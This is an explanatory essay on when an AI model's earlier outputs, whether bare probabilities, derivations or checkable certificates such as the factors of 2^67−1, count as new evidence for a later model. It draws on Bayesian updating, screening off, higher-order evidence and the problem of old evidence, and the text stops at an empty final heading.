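# When an AI model's own reasoning counts as new evidence

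## Bounded reasoners and the return of a model's own outputs

An AI model that predicts the world learns from a dataset of records, such as measurements, news reports and textbook pages. An earlier version of the model may have written some of these records. Some of those texts only repeat what the earlier version already believed, while others contain new calculations or proofs. Whether either kind can count as evidence for the later model depends on what evidence is and on what the later model could have worked out for itself.

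Suppose an earlier run of a model considered whether 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime (divisible only by itself and 1) and left one of three records. The first says only "probably not prime, 90%". This is a restated belief, a conclusion or probability that the model already held, given without the reasoning behind it. The second is a long argument that gives its intermediate results and concludes that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). A record like this, which shows the steps to its conclusion, is a derivation. The third is a single line, 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone who does the multiplication gets 2^67 − 1 and knows that the number is composite, no matter who wrote the line or why. This is a certificate, a short piece of output that makes it easy to check a result that was hard to find. How should each record change the probabilities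 of a later model that learns from it?

The number's history contains a human counterpart of all three. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n up to 257 for which, he stated, 2^n − 1 is prime. The list wrongly included 67. Mersenne gave no proof, and he obviously had not checked every case, as Corry observes in *Hunting Prime Numbers*. The mathematician Édouard Lucas nonetheless accepted the list as correct, and he went on believing that Mersenne had used a method that had since been lost.

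Lucas wrote in an 1891 book that he believed he had shown, "by very long calculations", that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are both composite. The first is composite, but Powers (1911), in *The Tenth Perfect Number*, proved that the second is prime. It is unclear how well Lucas had proved even the correct result, because Corry finds his remarks on 2^67 − 1 hesitant and at times contradictory.

Cole (1903) provided the certificate, the two factors of 2^67 − 1, in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. Lucas's method could show that a number has factors but could not find them, so Cole had to search. He looked for a divisor among the first sixteen million whole numbers and found none, then found the two factors by writing 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares. (Corry doubts the well-known story that Cole silently multiplied them out on a blackboard, to applause, because it rests on one unreliable narrator.)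 A computer now finds these factors in seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, but larger numbers are still hard to factor. In 1997 a team at Purdue University used about 100,000 computer hours to factor one 167-digit number into two parts, and checking their answer still takes one multiplication.

### Conditioning, in odds

How far should a reader of Lucas's book have moved towards "composite"? Bayesian reasoning represents beliefs as probabilities and gives a rule for updating them. The reasoner starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and then conditions on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the others by a common factor until they again sum to 1. The resulting probabilities are the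 posterior.

A reader who doesn't yet know whether 2^67 − 1 is prime can base a prior on the other numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is a prime below 100. There are 24 such primes besides 67, and lecture slides from the University of Connecticut (2018) list the ten for which 2^p − 1 is also prime. The other 14 give composite numbers, so the prior odds that 2^67 − 1 is composite are 14 to 10, or 7 to 5.

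Lucas's method, in the form that Powers later ran on 2^89 − 1, starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number under test. The number under test is prime if the remainder 0 turns up at the right stage, and composite if it never does. Powers points out that an error at any step would prevent the 0 from appearing. A slip can therefore make a prime look composite, but is unlikely to make a composite number look prime.

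Suppose, purely for illustration, that a calculator as careful as Lucas slips in one run out of five. If 2^67 − 1 is composite, the verdict "composite" is practically certain. If it is prime, that verdict has a probability of only 0.2. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the new odds follow by multiplication:

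posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor = 7/5 × 5 = 7

Odds of 7 to 1 are a probability of 87.5%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 120 such numbers, 70 are composite and 50 are prime. Lucas reports "composite" for all 70 composites and, by mistake, for 10 of the primes. Conditioning on his report excludes the other 40 primes, leaving 80 numbers, of which 70 are composite.

Both inputs can be disputed. According to the slides, the early cases mislead because small exponents give primes much more often than large ones. Among the other 13 prime exponents from 37 to 97, only 61 and 89 give primes. A reader who bases the prior on these starts at odds of 11 to 2 that the number is composite and ends at about 96%, with the Bayes factor still at 5. Someone who trusts Lucas's arithmetic less would lower the Bayes factor instead.

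A reader who multiplies Cole's two factors and gets 2^67 − 1 can assign zero probability to that number being prime, because a prime has no such factors. The reader doesn't need to estimate how careful anyone was.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from a proof

The calculation with Lucas's verdict breaks a rule of the theory it illustrates. The probabilities of all the ways the world could be sum to 1, so a statement that is true in all of them must have probability 1 from the start. The number 2^67 − 1 is composite in all of them, just as 1 + 1 is 2, but the calculation gives some probability to its being prime.

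Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) reach the same result in a different way in *Logical Induction*. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. But a true statement of mathematics follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian, even in 1644, must therefore be as sure that 2^67 − 1 is composite as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and people often fail to meet it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, mentions people who do not know the 12th digit of π, who miscount their change and accuse the cashier, or who make a stupid move at chess.

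A perfect Bayesian can have empirical uncertainty but not logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the two with a computer running a program that the observer knows. If the program's input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the observer's uncertainty about the output is empirical, and only further observation of the world can reduce it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not had time to work it out, the uncertainty is logical. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, so thinking alone can and should change the observer's mind. Most practical questions involve both kinds.

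Only a bounded reasoner, one with limited computing power, has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, so he may be unsure which game he is playing but never what a given game will do next. Emmy, like every human and every AI model, is part of the world she is trying to understand and smaller than it, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it.

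It would be odd to call such a reasoner irrational for its doubts. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to check a logical formula by drawing up its truth table. The formula is true in every row, so under orthodox theory the student should be certain of it before starting the table. Yet the student can reasonably be unsure at first and grow more confident with each completed row. Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a standard for ideal agents without limits on computation or memory, and loosens it for everyone else. Theories of logical uncertainty differ over which probabilities a bounded reasoner should hold in the meantime. The calculation about Lucas makes sense on these terms, as a bounded reader's way of handling a question they cannot yet settle. Cole also observed nothing new about the world between his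 first failed search and his success, but his computation ruled out a possibility that had been open to him.

### The target posterior and the Predictor

A trained model is a bounded reasoner too, and its answers need a different name from the ideal answers that they approximate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, draw this line in their proposal for Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world without pursuing goals in it. They begin with a prior P_0 over the ways the world might be and a dataset D_n of n records. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the target posterior:

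P_n = P_0( · | D_n)

The prior and the data completely determine P_n, but in general nobody can compute it. Developers can instead train the Predictor, Q, which estimates P_n(y | x) for a question y in a context x. The estimate is strictly between 0 and 1, and its quality depends on the available computing power.

P_n assigns probability exactly 1 to the statement that 2^67 − 1 is composite, whatever the dataset contains, while Q might assign it 0.9. P_n assigns 0.5 to the statement that an unseen fair coin landed heads, and so does a good Q. More computation can close the gap between Q and P_n for the number, but even a Predictor with unlimited computing power would assign 0.5 to the coin landing heads, because that uncertainty is already in P_n. Bengio and colleagues call a statement deducible when the evidence leaves it with probability 0 or 1. They add that finding out whether a statement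 is deducible can take a lot of computation, so they do not assume that Q can identify the deducible ones.

A bad prior or too few data can make P_n assign high probability to something false, and more computation on the same records would then only bring Q closer to the same mistake. Three questions therefore need separate answers: what is true of the world, what the existing data imply, and how reliable the reasoning behind a given record was. The first two have different answers for the coin, which may have landed heads even though the data imply a probability of one half. They have the same answer for 2^67 − 1, but the reliability of the reasoning is still a separate question, since Lucas was right about one number and wrong about another in the same sentence.

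What, then, does a proof add? Let t be the statement that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and let y be any other statement. Adding t to the data means conditioning on it:

P_n(y | t) = P_n(y and t) / P_n(t) = P_n(y) / 1 = P_n(y)

Nothing moves, for any y whatever. A proof of something that the data already imply leaves the target posterior where it was.

Seeing the two factors can still change the Predictor's answer. A model that could never have found them with its computing power may well be able to multiply them, and its probability should then rise from 0.9 to almost 1. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of effect when they let their system write out intermediate statements before it answers. They argue that a good proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate guess does. The effect isn't guaranteed, because a network might store both factors and never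 connect them with the question.

The equation covers the theorem t but not the event that a particular model wrote t down on a particular day. That event is an empirical fact to which P_n did not already give probability 1, so conditioning on it can change P_n on related matters, such as how good that model is at arithmetic. The probability of t stays at 1.

### How an answer gets back into the training data

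Suppose developers train a Predictor on D_n and release it. A user asks whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, receives one of the three records as an answer, and posts it on a forum. Somebody else copies the post to a web page about prime numbers. A year later the developers train a new Predictor on a larger dataset, which contains everything in D_n and much new material, including both the post and the copy. The old answer is now part of the evidence.

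On this route, no model learns from its own answers during training, because the developers fixed its dataset before it gave those answers. Bengio and colleagues require that the effects of a Predictor's released answers not feed back into the training run that produced the Predictor. If people later observe those effects, the observations may enter a future, larger dataset as ordinary records.

Text often loses information as it is passed on, most easily its provenance, meaning who or what produced it, when, and from which data. This happened with human authors long before there were language models. Mersenne's list leaves out 89, and so implies that 2^89 − 1 is composite. W. W. Rouse Ball, whom Powers quotes, repeated the claim in a popular book. He changed 67 to 61, presuming a misprint, and saw no other reason to doubt the list, although he admitted that nobody had definitely established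 it. Lucas's long calculations also indicated that 2^89 − 1 was composite. By 1911 a reader could find three authors who wrongly supported that conclusion, one of them relying on another.

The two factors of 2^67 − 1 could still be checked after such copying, because multiplying them gives the same result with or without a name and date attached. A later model cannot check a bare "90%" this way. Without the provenance, it cannot determine whether the figure came from a fresh calculation or from the same data it is training on, so it has no basis for choosing a Bayes factor. The same is true of the long argument until someone reworks its steps.

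## Why a restated belief says nothing new about the world

A later model may know that an earlier model calculated a bare percentage from records that the later model also has. In that case, the percentage should not change the later model's probabilities about the world.

Suppose half the wells in a district are contaminated. A test kit is positive for 80% of the contaminated wells and 20% of the clean ones, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of 4. One village's well tests positive. An AI model trained on this result moves from even odds to 4 to 1 and answers a user's question with "probably contaminated, 80%". The user posts the answer on a web page, and the next version of the model trains on both the test result and the page.

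Suppose 50 of 100 wells are contaminated, and a test kit gives a positive result for 40 of the contaminated wells and 10 of the clean ones. For each of these 50 positive results, the model would write "80%" as the chance of contamination. The next version of the model also has the test result, so it has already narrowed the 100 wells down to the same 50. Reading "80%" rules out none of them, so the chance of contamination is still 40 in 50.

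The argument works for any numbers. Let C be the claim, D the data and B the restated belief. Because the earlier model computed B from D, somebody who knows D can predict B equally well whether C is true or false. In symbols, P(B | C, D) = P(B | D). Bayes' rule then gives

P(C | D, B) = P(C | D) × P(B | C, D) / P(B | D) = P(C | D)

Language models choose their words partly at random, and people miscopy figures. The equation still holds in both cases, as long as the randomness is independent of the claim. If a random tenth of the "80%" answers are changed to "20%" before they are posted to the web, "80%" appears for 36 contaminated wells and 9 clean ones, and 36 out of 45 is still 80%. Of the five wells with a garbled "20%", four are contaminated, which is also 80%.

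Philosophers say that the data screen off the restated belief. This means that the belief makes a claim more probable for someone who knows nothing else, but makes no difference for someone who knows the data. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from Hans Reichenbach. In Weatherson's example, a detective dusts for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the crime scene. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there, the prints add nothing to the case for guilt.

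### Counting the same data twice

A web page with "80%" on it looks like one more source. A model that treats the page as a new result, as strong as the test, will multiply its odds by 4 again. If another site has copied the page, the model may multiply them a third time.

| Records about the well | Odds if each record counts as fresh | Resulting probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
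| Test result | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test result and the model's answer | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Test result, the answer and a copy of it | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.80 |

The higher figures would be right if the well had also tested positive with a second and a third kit whose errors were independent. A second kit would give a positive result for 32 of the 40 contaminated wells but only 2 of the 10 clean ones, so the odds of contamination after two positive results would be 16 to 1. Copies of a page don't rule out any clean wells. A model that assigned a 0.985 probability of contamination to each of the 50 wells would expect fewer than one to be clean, but ten are.

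Lasonen-Aarnio's *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?* describes the same error in a conversation. Someone hears from Laura that it is −15°C outside, then hears it again from Dave and becomes more confident, despite knowing that Dave repeats whatever Laura says about the weather. The added confidence would still be a mistake if Dave repeated Laura only 80% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin to decide what to say, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the temperature.

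The later model often cannot tell a copy from a fresh result, so how far it should update depends on how likely it thinks each is. Suppose a page says only that the well is contaminated, and the model thinks it equally likely that the page reports a second kit's result or repeats the earlier model. A copy would say "contaminated" whether or not the well is. The probability of seeing this page is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the well is contaminated and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is clean. The Bayes factor is 1.5, which raises the odds of contamination from 4:1 to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%.

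The equation also requires that B came from D alone. *Screening off*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says that experts' agreement adds nothing for someone who already knows their arguments, unless their opinions are connected to the truth in some other way. If the user who asked about the well had mentioned that three neighbours were ill, the model's answer could have depended on an observation that is not in D.

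### Missing and forgotten data

A restated belief can be useful when the later model lacks some of the earlier data. For example, the developers may have lost the right to use the test result, or a filter may have removed it, while the web page stayed in the dataset. The page then narrows the 100 wells to the 50 that tested positive, just as the test result would have, so the later model should go from even odds to 4 to 1, though a copy of the page still adds nothing.

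The right Bayes factor is less obvious when the two models' evidence partly overlaps. Suppose the earlier model had two positive results from independent kits and wrote "94%", or about 16 to 1, while the later model has only one of those results and so starts at 4 to 1. The later model should also end at 16 to 1, so the page has a Bayes factor of 4, which comes from the test the later model lacks. If the later model multiplied its own 4 to 1 by the 16 to 1 on the page, it would count the shared test twice.

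The later model may also have data that the earlier one never saw. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) uses "guru" for an advisor to whose judgment someone defers completely. A person who has evidence the guru lacks should believe what they expect the guru would believe after learning it. The earlier model, acting as the guru, might have written "80%" based on a test the later model lacks. If a new kit has since given a negative result that cuts the odds by a factor of four, the guru's odds of 4 to 1 would fall to even, and the later model should answer 50%.

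Forgetting is different, because the test result is still in the dataset but the trained model has retained too little of it to use. Reading "80%" leaves the target posterior unchanged but restores information the Predictor failed to retain. Lasonen-Aarnio mentions a human case in which someone has lost all their evidence to amnesia and knows only what they concluded from it.

A conclusion is harder to correct once the evidence for it is forgotten. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, retells a case from Gilbert Harman. Karen draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence, then forgets the evidence. She later learns something that would have shown her that the evidence was misleading, but she doesn't see the connection and keeps her belief. Similarly, a model that has kept "80%" but lost the test result behind it could read that the manufacturer had recalled the test kits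 and see no reason to change its answer about the well.

### When the reported probability took costly computation

Sometimes the later model has all the data but cannot work out P(C | D). Suppose the dataset contains thousands of measurements of rainfall, soil and groundwater, and calculating a probability for this well from them requires a long simulation. An earlier model ran the simulation but recorded only its answer, "80%". The later model has the same measurements but cannot run the simulation. It can tell only that the measurements support either 80% or 20%, considers both equally likely, and so answers 50%.

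Suppose also that the earlier model gets such simulations right nine times out of ten and otherwise arrives at the wrong one of the two figures. After reading "80%", the later model should be 90% sure that the measurements support 80%. Its probability that the well is contaminated becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

This is a large change, although nobody has observed anything new about the well. If the later model treated the earlier one as fully reliable, its probability would rise to 0.80. A second run of the simulation with the same result would raise the probability to about 0.79 if the two runs made errors independently, and to less if they tended to make the same ones. More runs cannot raise it past 0.80, because every run concerns what the same measurements support, and the target posterior given those measurements is 0.80.

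Philosophers call evidence of this kind higher-order evidence. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes two uses of the term. It can mean evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports, or evidence about whether one's ways of responding to that evidence are reliable. Lasonen-Aarnio compares the first kind to a typed transcript of a badly handwritten document. A reader who has the original can still learn what it says from the transcript, even if the typist sometimes makes mistakes.

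*Is higher-order evidence evidence?* (Tal, 2020) takes an opposing view of information that one's beliefs are irrational. The information is misleading if the beliefs are rational, and superfluous if they are not, since the original evidence then already requires a correction. Something similar is true of the target posterior, which already reflects the data correctly. But 50% was the best the later model could do without the simulation, and it could not have found the better answer in its own data.

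This case makes a restated belief harder to distinguish from a derivation, because both can give a reader the result of a computation that the reader has not done. Whether "80%" is redundant depends partly on the reader. A model that would need a month to run the simulation gains a great deal from the figure, while one that could run it in a second gains nothing. Only the derivation has steps that the reader can rework. Many records fall between the two, such as a percentage followed by the words "from a groundwater simulation".

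### The detective, the chief and the diary

People also come across their own old conclusions without the reasoning behind them, both in memory and in writing. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett asks whether the two cases are the same. He imagines a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed the murder. The detective later reports this to the chief of police without thinking of the clues. Years afterwards, having forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he finds a lost diary in which he had written that it was Plum.

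According to Barnett, whether the detective's belief is justified when he speaks to the chief depends on whether the clues were good evidence against Plum. The chief does not know the clues, so whether his belief is justified depends on his own reasons for thinking the detective reliable. The detective with the diary is in the same position as the chief, even though he wrote the diary himself.

Barnett uses pairs of beliefs to argue for treating the diary like another person's word. Sherlock makes one claim for good reasons and Clouseau makes an unrelated claim for bad ones, but a listener has no reason to trust either of them more. It would be irrational for the listener to believe Sherlock and not Clouseau, so if he believes both, the two beliefs must be equally justified. Now suppose someone reads two of his own conclusions in an old diary, one reached for good reasons and the other for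 bad ones. If he reads only the conclusions, he has no more basis for preferring one than the listener had. The bad conclusion is his own fault, but knowing that doesn't help him identify it.

Someone who remembers both beliefs and the reasons for them is better off, because the bad reasons are still available and this person can justifiably give up the belief that rests on them. Barnett explains the difference by people's reasons for holding their beliefs. The clues remain the detective's reason for believing that it was Plum, even while he is thinking about something else. When he reads the diary years later, he forms a new belief, and his reason for it is the diary entry.

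Barnett calls the opposing view the diary model of memory. On this view, a person who remembers something first becomes aware of seeming to remember it, and then needs grounds for trusting such memories, as the chief needs grounds for trusting the detective. The philosopher John Pollock defended this view by appealing to the limits of attention. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so they work through a long argument a few lines at a time. By the end they are no longer thinking about the premises, so Pollock thought they must rely on seeming to remember the earlier lines. Barnett replies that a person's reasons for a belief do not change from moment to moment with their attention.

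In his paper on memory, Weatherson agrees with Barnett's conclusion and adds an argument from mathematics. In his example, Tamati uses a theorem he remembers to prove a new result. If the diary model were right, the proof would depend on a psychological fact, that Tamati seems to remember the theorem. He would then know his result partly from observing himself, which is an odd account of mathematical knowledge. Weatherson also points out that people learn how reliable memory is by using it, so they cannot need to know its reliability before they may trust it.

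Barnett's argument covers cases in which a person keeps both the belief and the evidence for a short time, but human memory is often less faithful. Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports that, on the prevailing view, people partly reconstruct an event when they remember it, rather than simply retrieving a stored record. Comparing memory to a diary is more plausible when a belief has lost its reasons or changed since the person formed it. Frise also describes a problem for theories that treat having believed something as a reason to keep believing it. Someone who still had the original evidence would seem to gain extra justification just from remembering the conclusion, as if counting the same evidence twice could raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. Several philosophers deny that remembering adds justification in this way.

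### Can one's own opinion be evidence?

The philosopher David Christensen, whom Lasonen-Aarnio quotes, describes doing a calculation in his head and getting 43. Reflecting that he just got 43 should not make him more confident in the answer, but learning that a reliable friend also got 43 should. Many philosophers conclude that evidence about one's own present opinions is inert, meaning it should change nothing, while evidence about other people's opinions is not.

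Lasonen-Aarnio disagrees, assuming that people do not always know exactly what they think. In her central argument, a thinker is unsure which probability her evidence supports, but believes she is more than 50% likely to have settled on the right value, whatever it is. She then learns that her own probability is 0.9. This was more than 50% likely if 0.9 is right, but less than 50% likely if another value is right, because she would then probably have settled on that value instead. So learning her own probability should make her more confident that her evidence supports 0.9. The later model's reasoning about the simulation has the same form.

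She also asks why it should matter whose opinion it is. In one of her examples, some diners with poor French try to work out from the same clues whether a bistro owner is about to serve them bone marrow soup. One diner learns that somebody at the table is confident the soup is coming and somebody else is confident it isn't. She takes both opinions into account, then discovers that she is the doubter. If her own opinion gives her no evidence, she must now disregard the doubter, even though she has learned nothing about how well the doubter reads the clues.

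The well example suggests that a model should discount an opinion that its current probability already includes, whoever wrote it. Labeling a text as the work of an earlier version of the model is useful because such a text is more likely to share the model's data and mistakes, but the label doesn't make the text worthless.

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that learning about one's own opinion can sometimes be evidence about the world, as well as about what the evidence supports. For example, someone looks from a distance at a clock without markings. The minute hand points to 20 past, but she can locate it only to within two minutes, so she spreads her confidence evenly over the five positions from 18 to 22. She should therefore give probability 0.6 to the claim that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. If the hand were at 18 or 22, the right probability would be 0.4. So 0.6 is the right probability exactly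 when the claim is true, and any evidence that 0.6 is right is also evidence about where the hand is.

The example works because the viewer's evidence depends on where the hand is, and she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. A training dataset, by contrast, is a fixed file, so learning the value of the target posterior tells a model what the file implies but nothing more about the world.

### Which case fits a model reading its own text

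Suppose developers train a new model from scratch on both a test result and an earlier model's answer based on that result. The answer may help the new model if the result is hard to interpret, but the new model should not count it as additional evidence. If the result is missing from the dataset, the new model has to judge how reliable the earlier model was.

Developers can also continue training an existing model. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may still hold what it learned from the test result even if that result is no longer in the training data. The weights are then like memory and the old text is like the diary, and both come from the same test. If a model already answers 80% because of the test, reading its own "80%" should not raise its answer, though ordinary training does not guarantee this. If the weights have kept only the conclusion, the model is more like Karen,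 and its memory has the same weakness as a diary entry without reasons.

A model that consults its own notes before every answer is closer to Otto, another character Barnett discusses. Otto has chronic memory loss and looks up everything in a notebook, including the address of a museum. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who invented him, argue that the notebook is part of his mind. Barnett doubts this, but accepts that if they are right, Otto is in the position of someone who remembers. In Barnett's version Otto also writes down who told him the address, so the notebook still includes the reason for his belief, whereas a note containing only "80%" would not.

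The weights may also hold only part of what the model learned, so none of these comparisons settles what it should do. Suppose the model answers 65% about the well before it reads its old answer of 80%. If the 65% comes from a partial memory of the same test, the model should go no higher than 80%. If the 65% comes from other evidence, such as reports of illness in the village, and the weights retain nothing of the test, the odds multiply to about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Both cases start from the same two answers, so the model cannot choose between 80% and 88% unless it knows which data lie behind each answer.

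## How a proof or computation changes a bounded reasoner's probabilities

A proof or calculation shows how someone reached a conclusion, which a bare "80%" does not. A bounded reasoner who follows the steps may end up with different probabilities without having observed anything new. Philosophers have argued about what rule this change should follow, mostly using one example, Albert Einstein's November 1915 calculation of the precession of Mercury's orbit.

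Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts a little each century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). When Einstein worked out what his new theory of gravitation, general relativity, implied for Mercury, astronomers had known for more than half a century that the real shift was larger. They put the unexplained part at 45 seconds, give or take 5. Einstein calculated that general relativity adds 43. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that the result gave him heart palpitations.

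In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian reasoning cannot explain why the result should have made Einstein more confident. Let T be the theory and E the unexplained shift. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1, and P(E | T) = 1 as well. Conditioning on E then gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It also applies to Copernicus and Newton, who argued from observations that were older than their theories. Allowing for slight uncertainty about an observation does little to solve the problem. If Einstein was already 99% sure of E, conditioning on it could multiply the probability of his theory by at most 1/0.99, for example from 20% to 20.2%.

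### Conditioning on an entailment

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered Glymour in 1983. Einstein knew the theory and he knew the shift, but until he did the calculation he did not know that one follows from the other. Call this missing fact R, for "T entails E". Garber treats R as the new evidence, and conditions on it as on any observation:

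P_new(T) = P_old(T | R)

A theory that somebody built to fit E gets no boost from this rule, since its inventor knew R from the start.

An obvious obstacle is that R is a mathematical truth, so logical omniscience requires it to have probability 1 from the start. The usual argument for this requirement is about betting. A reasoner is coherent if no set of bets matching its probabilities would lose money in every possible state of the world. If T entails E, it does so in every state, so a bet against R always loses.

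Garber replies that this depends on which states the reasoner has to consider. He compares the traditional approach to building a scientific robot, with a language that can express every hypothesis and every proof. He would rather have a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the few sentences that matter to the problem. On this calculator T, E and R are unanalysed sentences, and each may be true or false. The one restriction is that if T and R are both true, E must be true too. A bet against R no longer loses in every state, so R can have a probability between 0 and 1. With E certain, four states remain, and Garber gives them these probabilities in an example:

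| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of T starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Learning R rules out the right-hand column and raises the probability of T to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, although E was certain throughout.

Ian Hacking had gone further in the same direction in 1967. He counted a proposition as possible for a person as long as that person does not know it to be false, even if it is logically impossible. Garber acknowledges the similarity between their views. He finds it absurd that Bayesian theory allows a reasoner not to know the number of volumes in the Library of Congress but requires them to know the first prime number after a million.

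He also considers a rival rule, which he traces to the statistician I. J. Good. On learning that T entails E, the reasoner sets P(E | T) to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are all consistent with one another again. This rule does not determine how the other probabilities should change. In Einstein's case it would change nothing, because P(E | T) was 1 before he began.

### What the Mercury calculation was worth

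R raises the probability of T only if T is more likely to entail E when T is true than when it is false. This condition fails in Garber's example, where a hypothesis in biology is no more likely to entail the laws of planetary motion if it is true than if it is false. The condition is plausible for a theory of gravitation, and made-up numbers show how it works.

Suppose that, of 100 theories as promising as Einstein's looked before he did the calculation, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. A right theory will often give the whole unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, but it may give less if something else also disturbs Mercury. A wrong theory could give a shift of almost any size.

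| What the calculation gives | Right theories (of 20) | Wrong theories (of 80) | Chance that such a theory is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 43 seconds | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Too little, but another cause might supply the rest | 8 | 48 | 14% |
| A figure that no other cause could repair | 0 | 28 | 0% |

The first result has a Bayes factor of (12/20) / (4/80) = 12, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:1. The probability of a claim about the world rises from 20% to 75% without any new observation. The target posterior would not change, because it already reflected the theory's fit with Mercury's orbit.

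The second row has a historical counterpart. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso did a similar calculation with an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 seconds. They checked whether the Sun's rotation could supply the rest, but its effect was much too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the theory. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, because the shortfall was disappointing but didn't refute the theory. A drop from 20% to 14% fits that description. They add that a prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory. In the manuscript, Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside a figure of 1,821 seconds, which was wrong because he had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large.

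Before doing the calculation, nobody could expect it to raise the theory's probability on average. Of the 100 theories, 16 would fall in the first row, 56 in the second and 28 in the third. The average of the three final probabilities, weighted by these numbers, is again 20%.

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

The main objection to Garber's proposal, from van Fraassen (1988) in *The problem of old evidence*, is that it doesn't ensure that R means "T entails E". Garber requires only that someone who accepts T and R must also accept E. The sentence "T and E" meets that requirement too, but it doesn't mean that T entails E.

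Van Fraassen therefore wants to add a counterpart of conditional proof, the rule that lets a logician assume T, derive E, and conclude that T entails E. In the probabilistic version, R should be certain if E is certain given T under every set of probabilities in some suitable range. The natural range is every set the reasoner could reach by further learning. But Einstein was already certain of E, and conditioning never raises a probability from zero. E would therefore be certain given T under all those sets, and R would have probability 1 before he had calculated anything. Van Fraassen proves that under these conditions R has the same probability as "T is false or E is true", which anyone certain of E already accepts.

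He sees one possible solution, which is to include the probabilities that the reasoner might have had without knowing E. He thinks this is hopeless, because nobody can say what physicists would have believed about gravitation if no one had ever noticed the problem with Mercury's orbit.

Garber's defenders could refuse the extra requirement. Someone who is certain of E is certain of it given any theory, including one about the breeding of fruit flies, but that doesn't mean the fruit-fly theory entails Mercury's orbit. On Garber's account, the meaning of R comes from outside the calculator. The scientist knows what a derivation is, and uses that knowledge to choose a probability for R and to recognize a derivation when they see one. This is a fair reply, but it limits the proposal to telling a reasoner who already understands entailment how to adjust their probabilities.

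A second complaint is that Garber shows how R can raise the probability of T without saying when it should. To fill this gap, Richard Jeffrey assumed that learning that a theory entails either E or its opposite does not make the theory less probable. Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) objects that this confuses how useful a theory is to investigate with how probable it is. A theory that makes definite predictions is more useful to investigate, but it also runs more risk of being wrong. The philosopher John Earman found that if the reasoner thinks T equally likely to entail E and to entail its opposite, then under Jeffrey's assumption learning R must at least double the probability of T, which is impossible if T starts above 50%.

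Sprenger proposes to judge the matter from the position of a scientist who understands the theory but lacks the full record of observations, and so is not yet certain of E. He then needs three conditions. If T is true and entails E, E is certain. If T is true but does not entail E, E must not be too close to certain. If T is false, whether T entails E does not affect the probability of E. He illustrates the last condition with a man who has had to cancel a ski trip and says he would have bought a new winter jacket for it. The remark shouldn't change anyone's view on whether he will buy one. Under these conditions, learning that T entails E always raises the probability of T. But different people may assign the imagined scientist different probabilities, which brings back a version of van Fraassen's worry.

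Glymour accepted part of Garber's answer. He agreed that the discovery of a logical connection is what matters, but he thought the change in degree of belief was at best a side effect of that discovery. He wanted an account of the connection. However, a bounded reasoner deciding how much to rely on a theory needs to know the size of the change.

The proposal also works best for strict deduction, but many useful analyses show only that a theory would make the known facts likely. In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) concludes that attempts to extend the proposal to such cases are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation.

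### What a reasoner can reach in n steps

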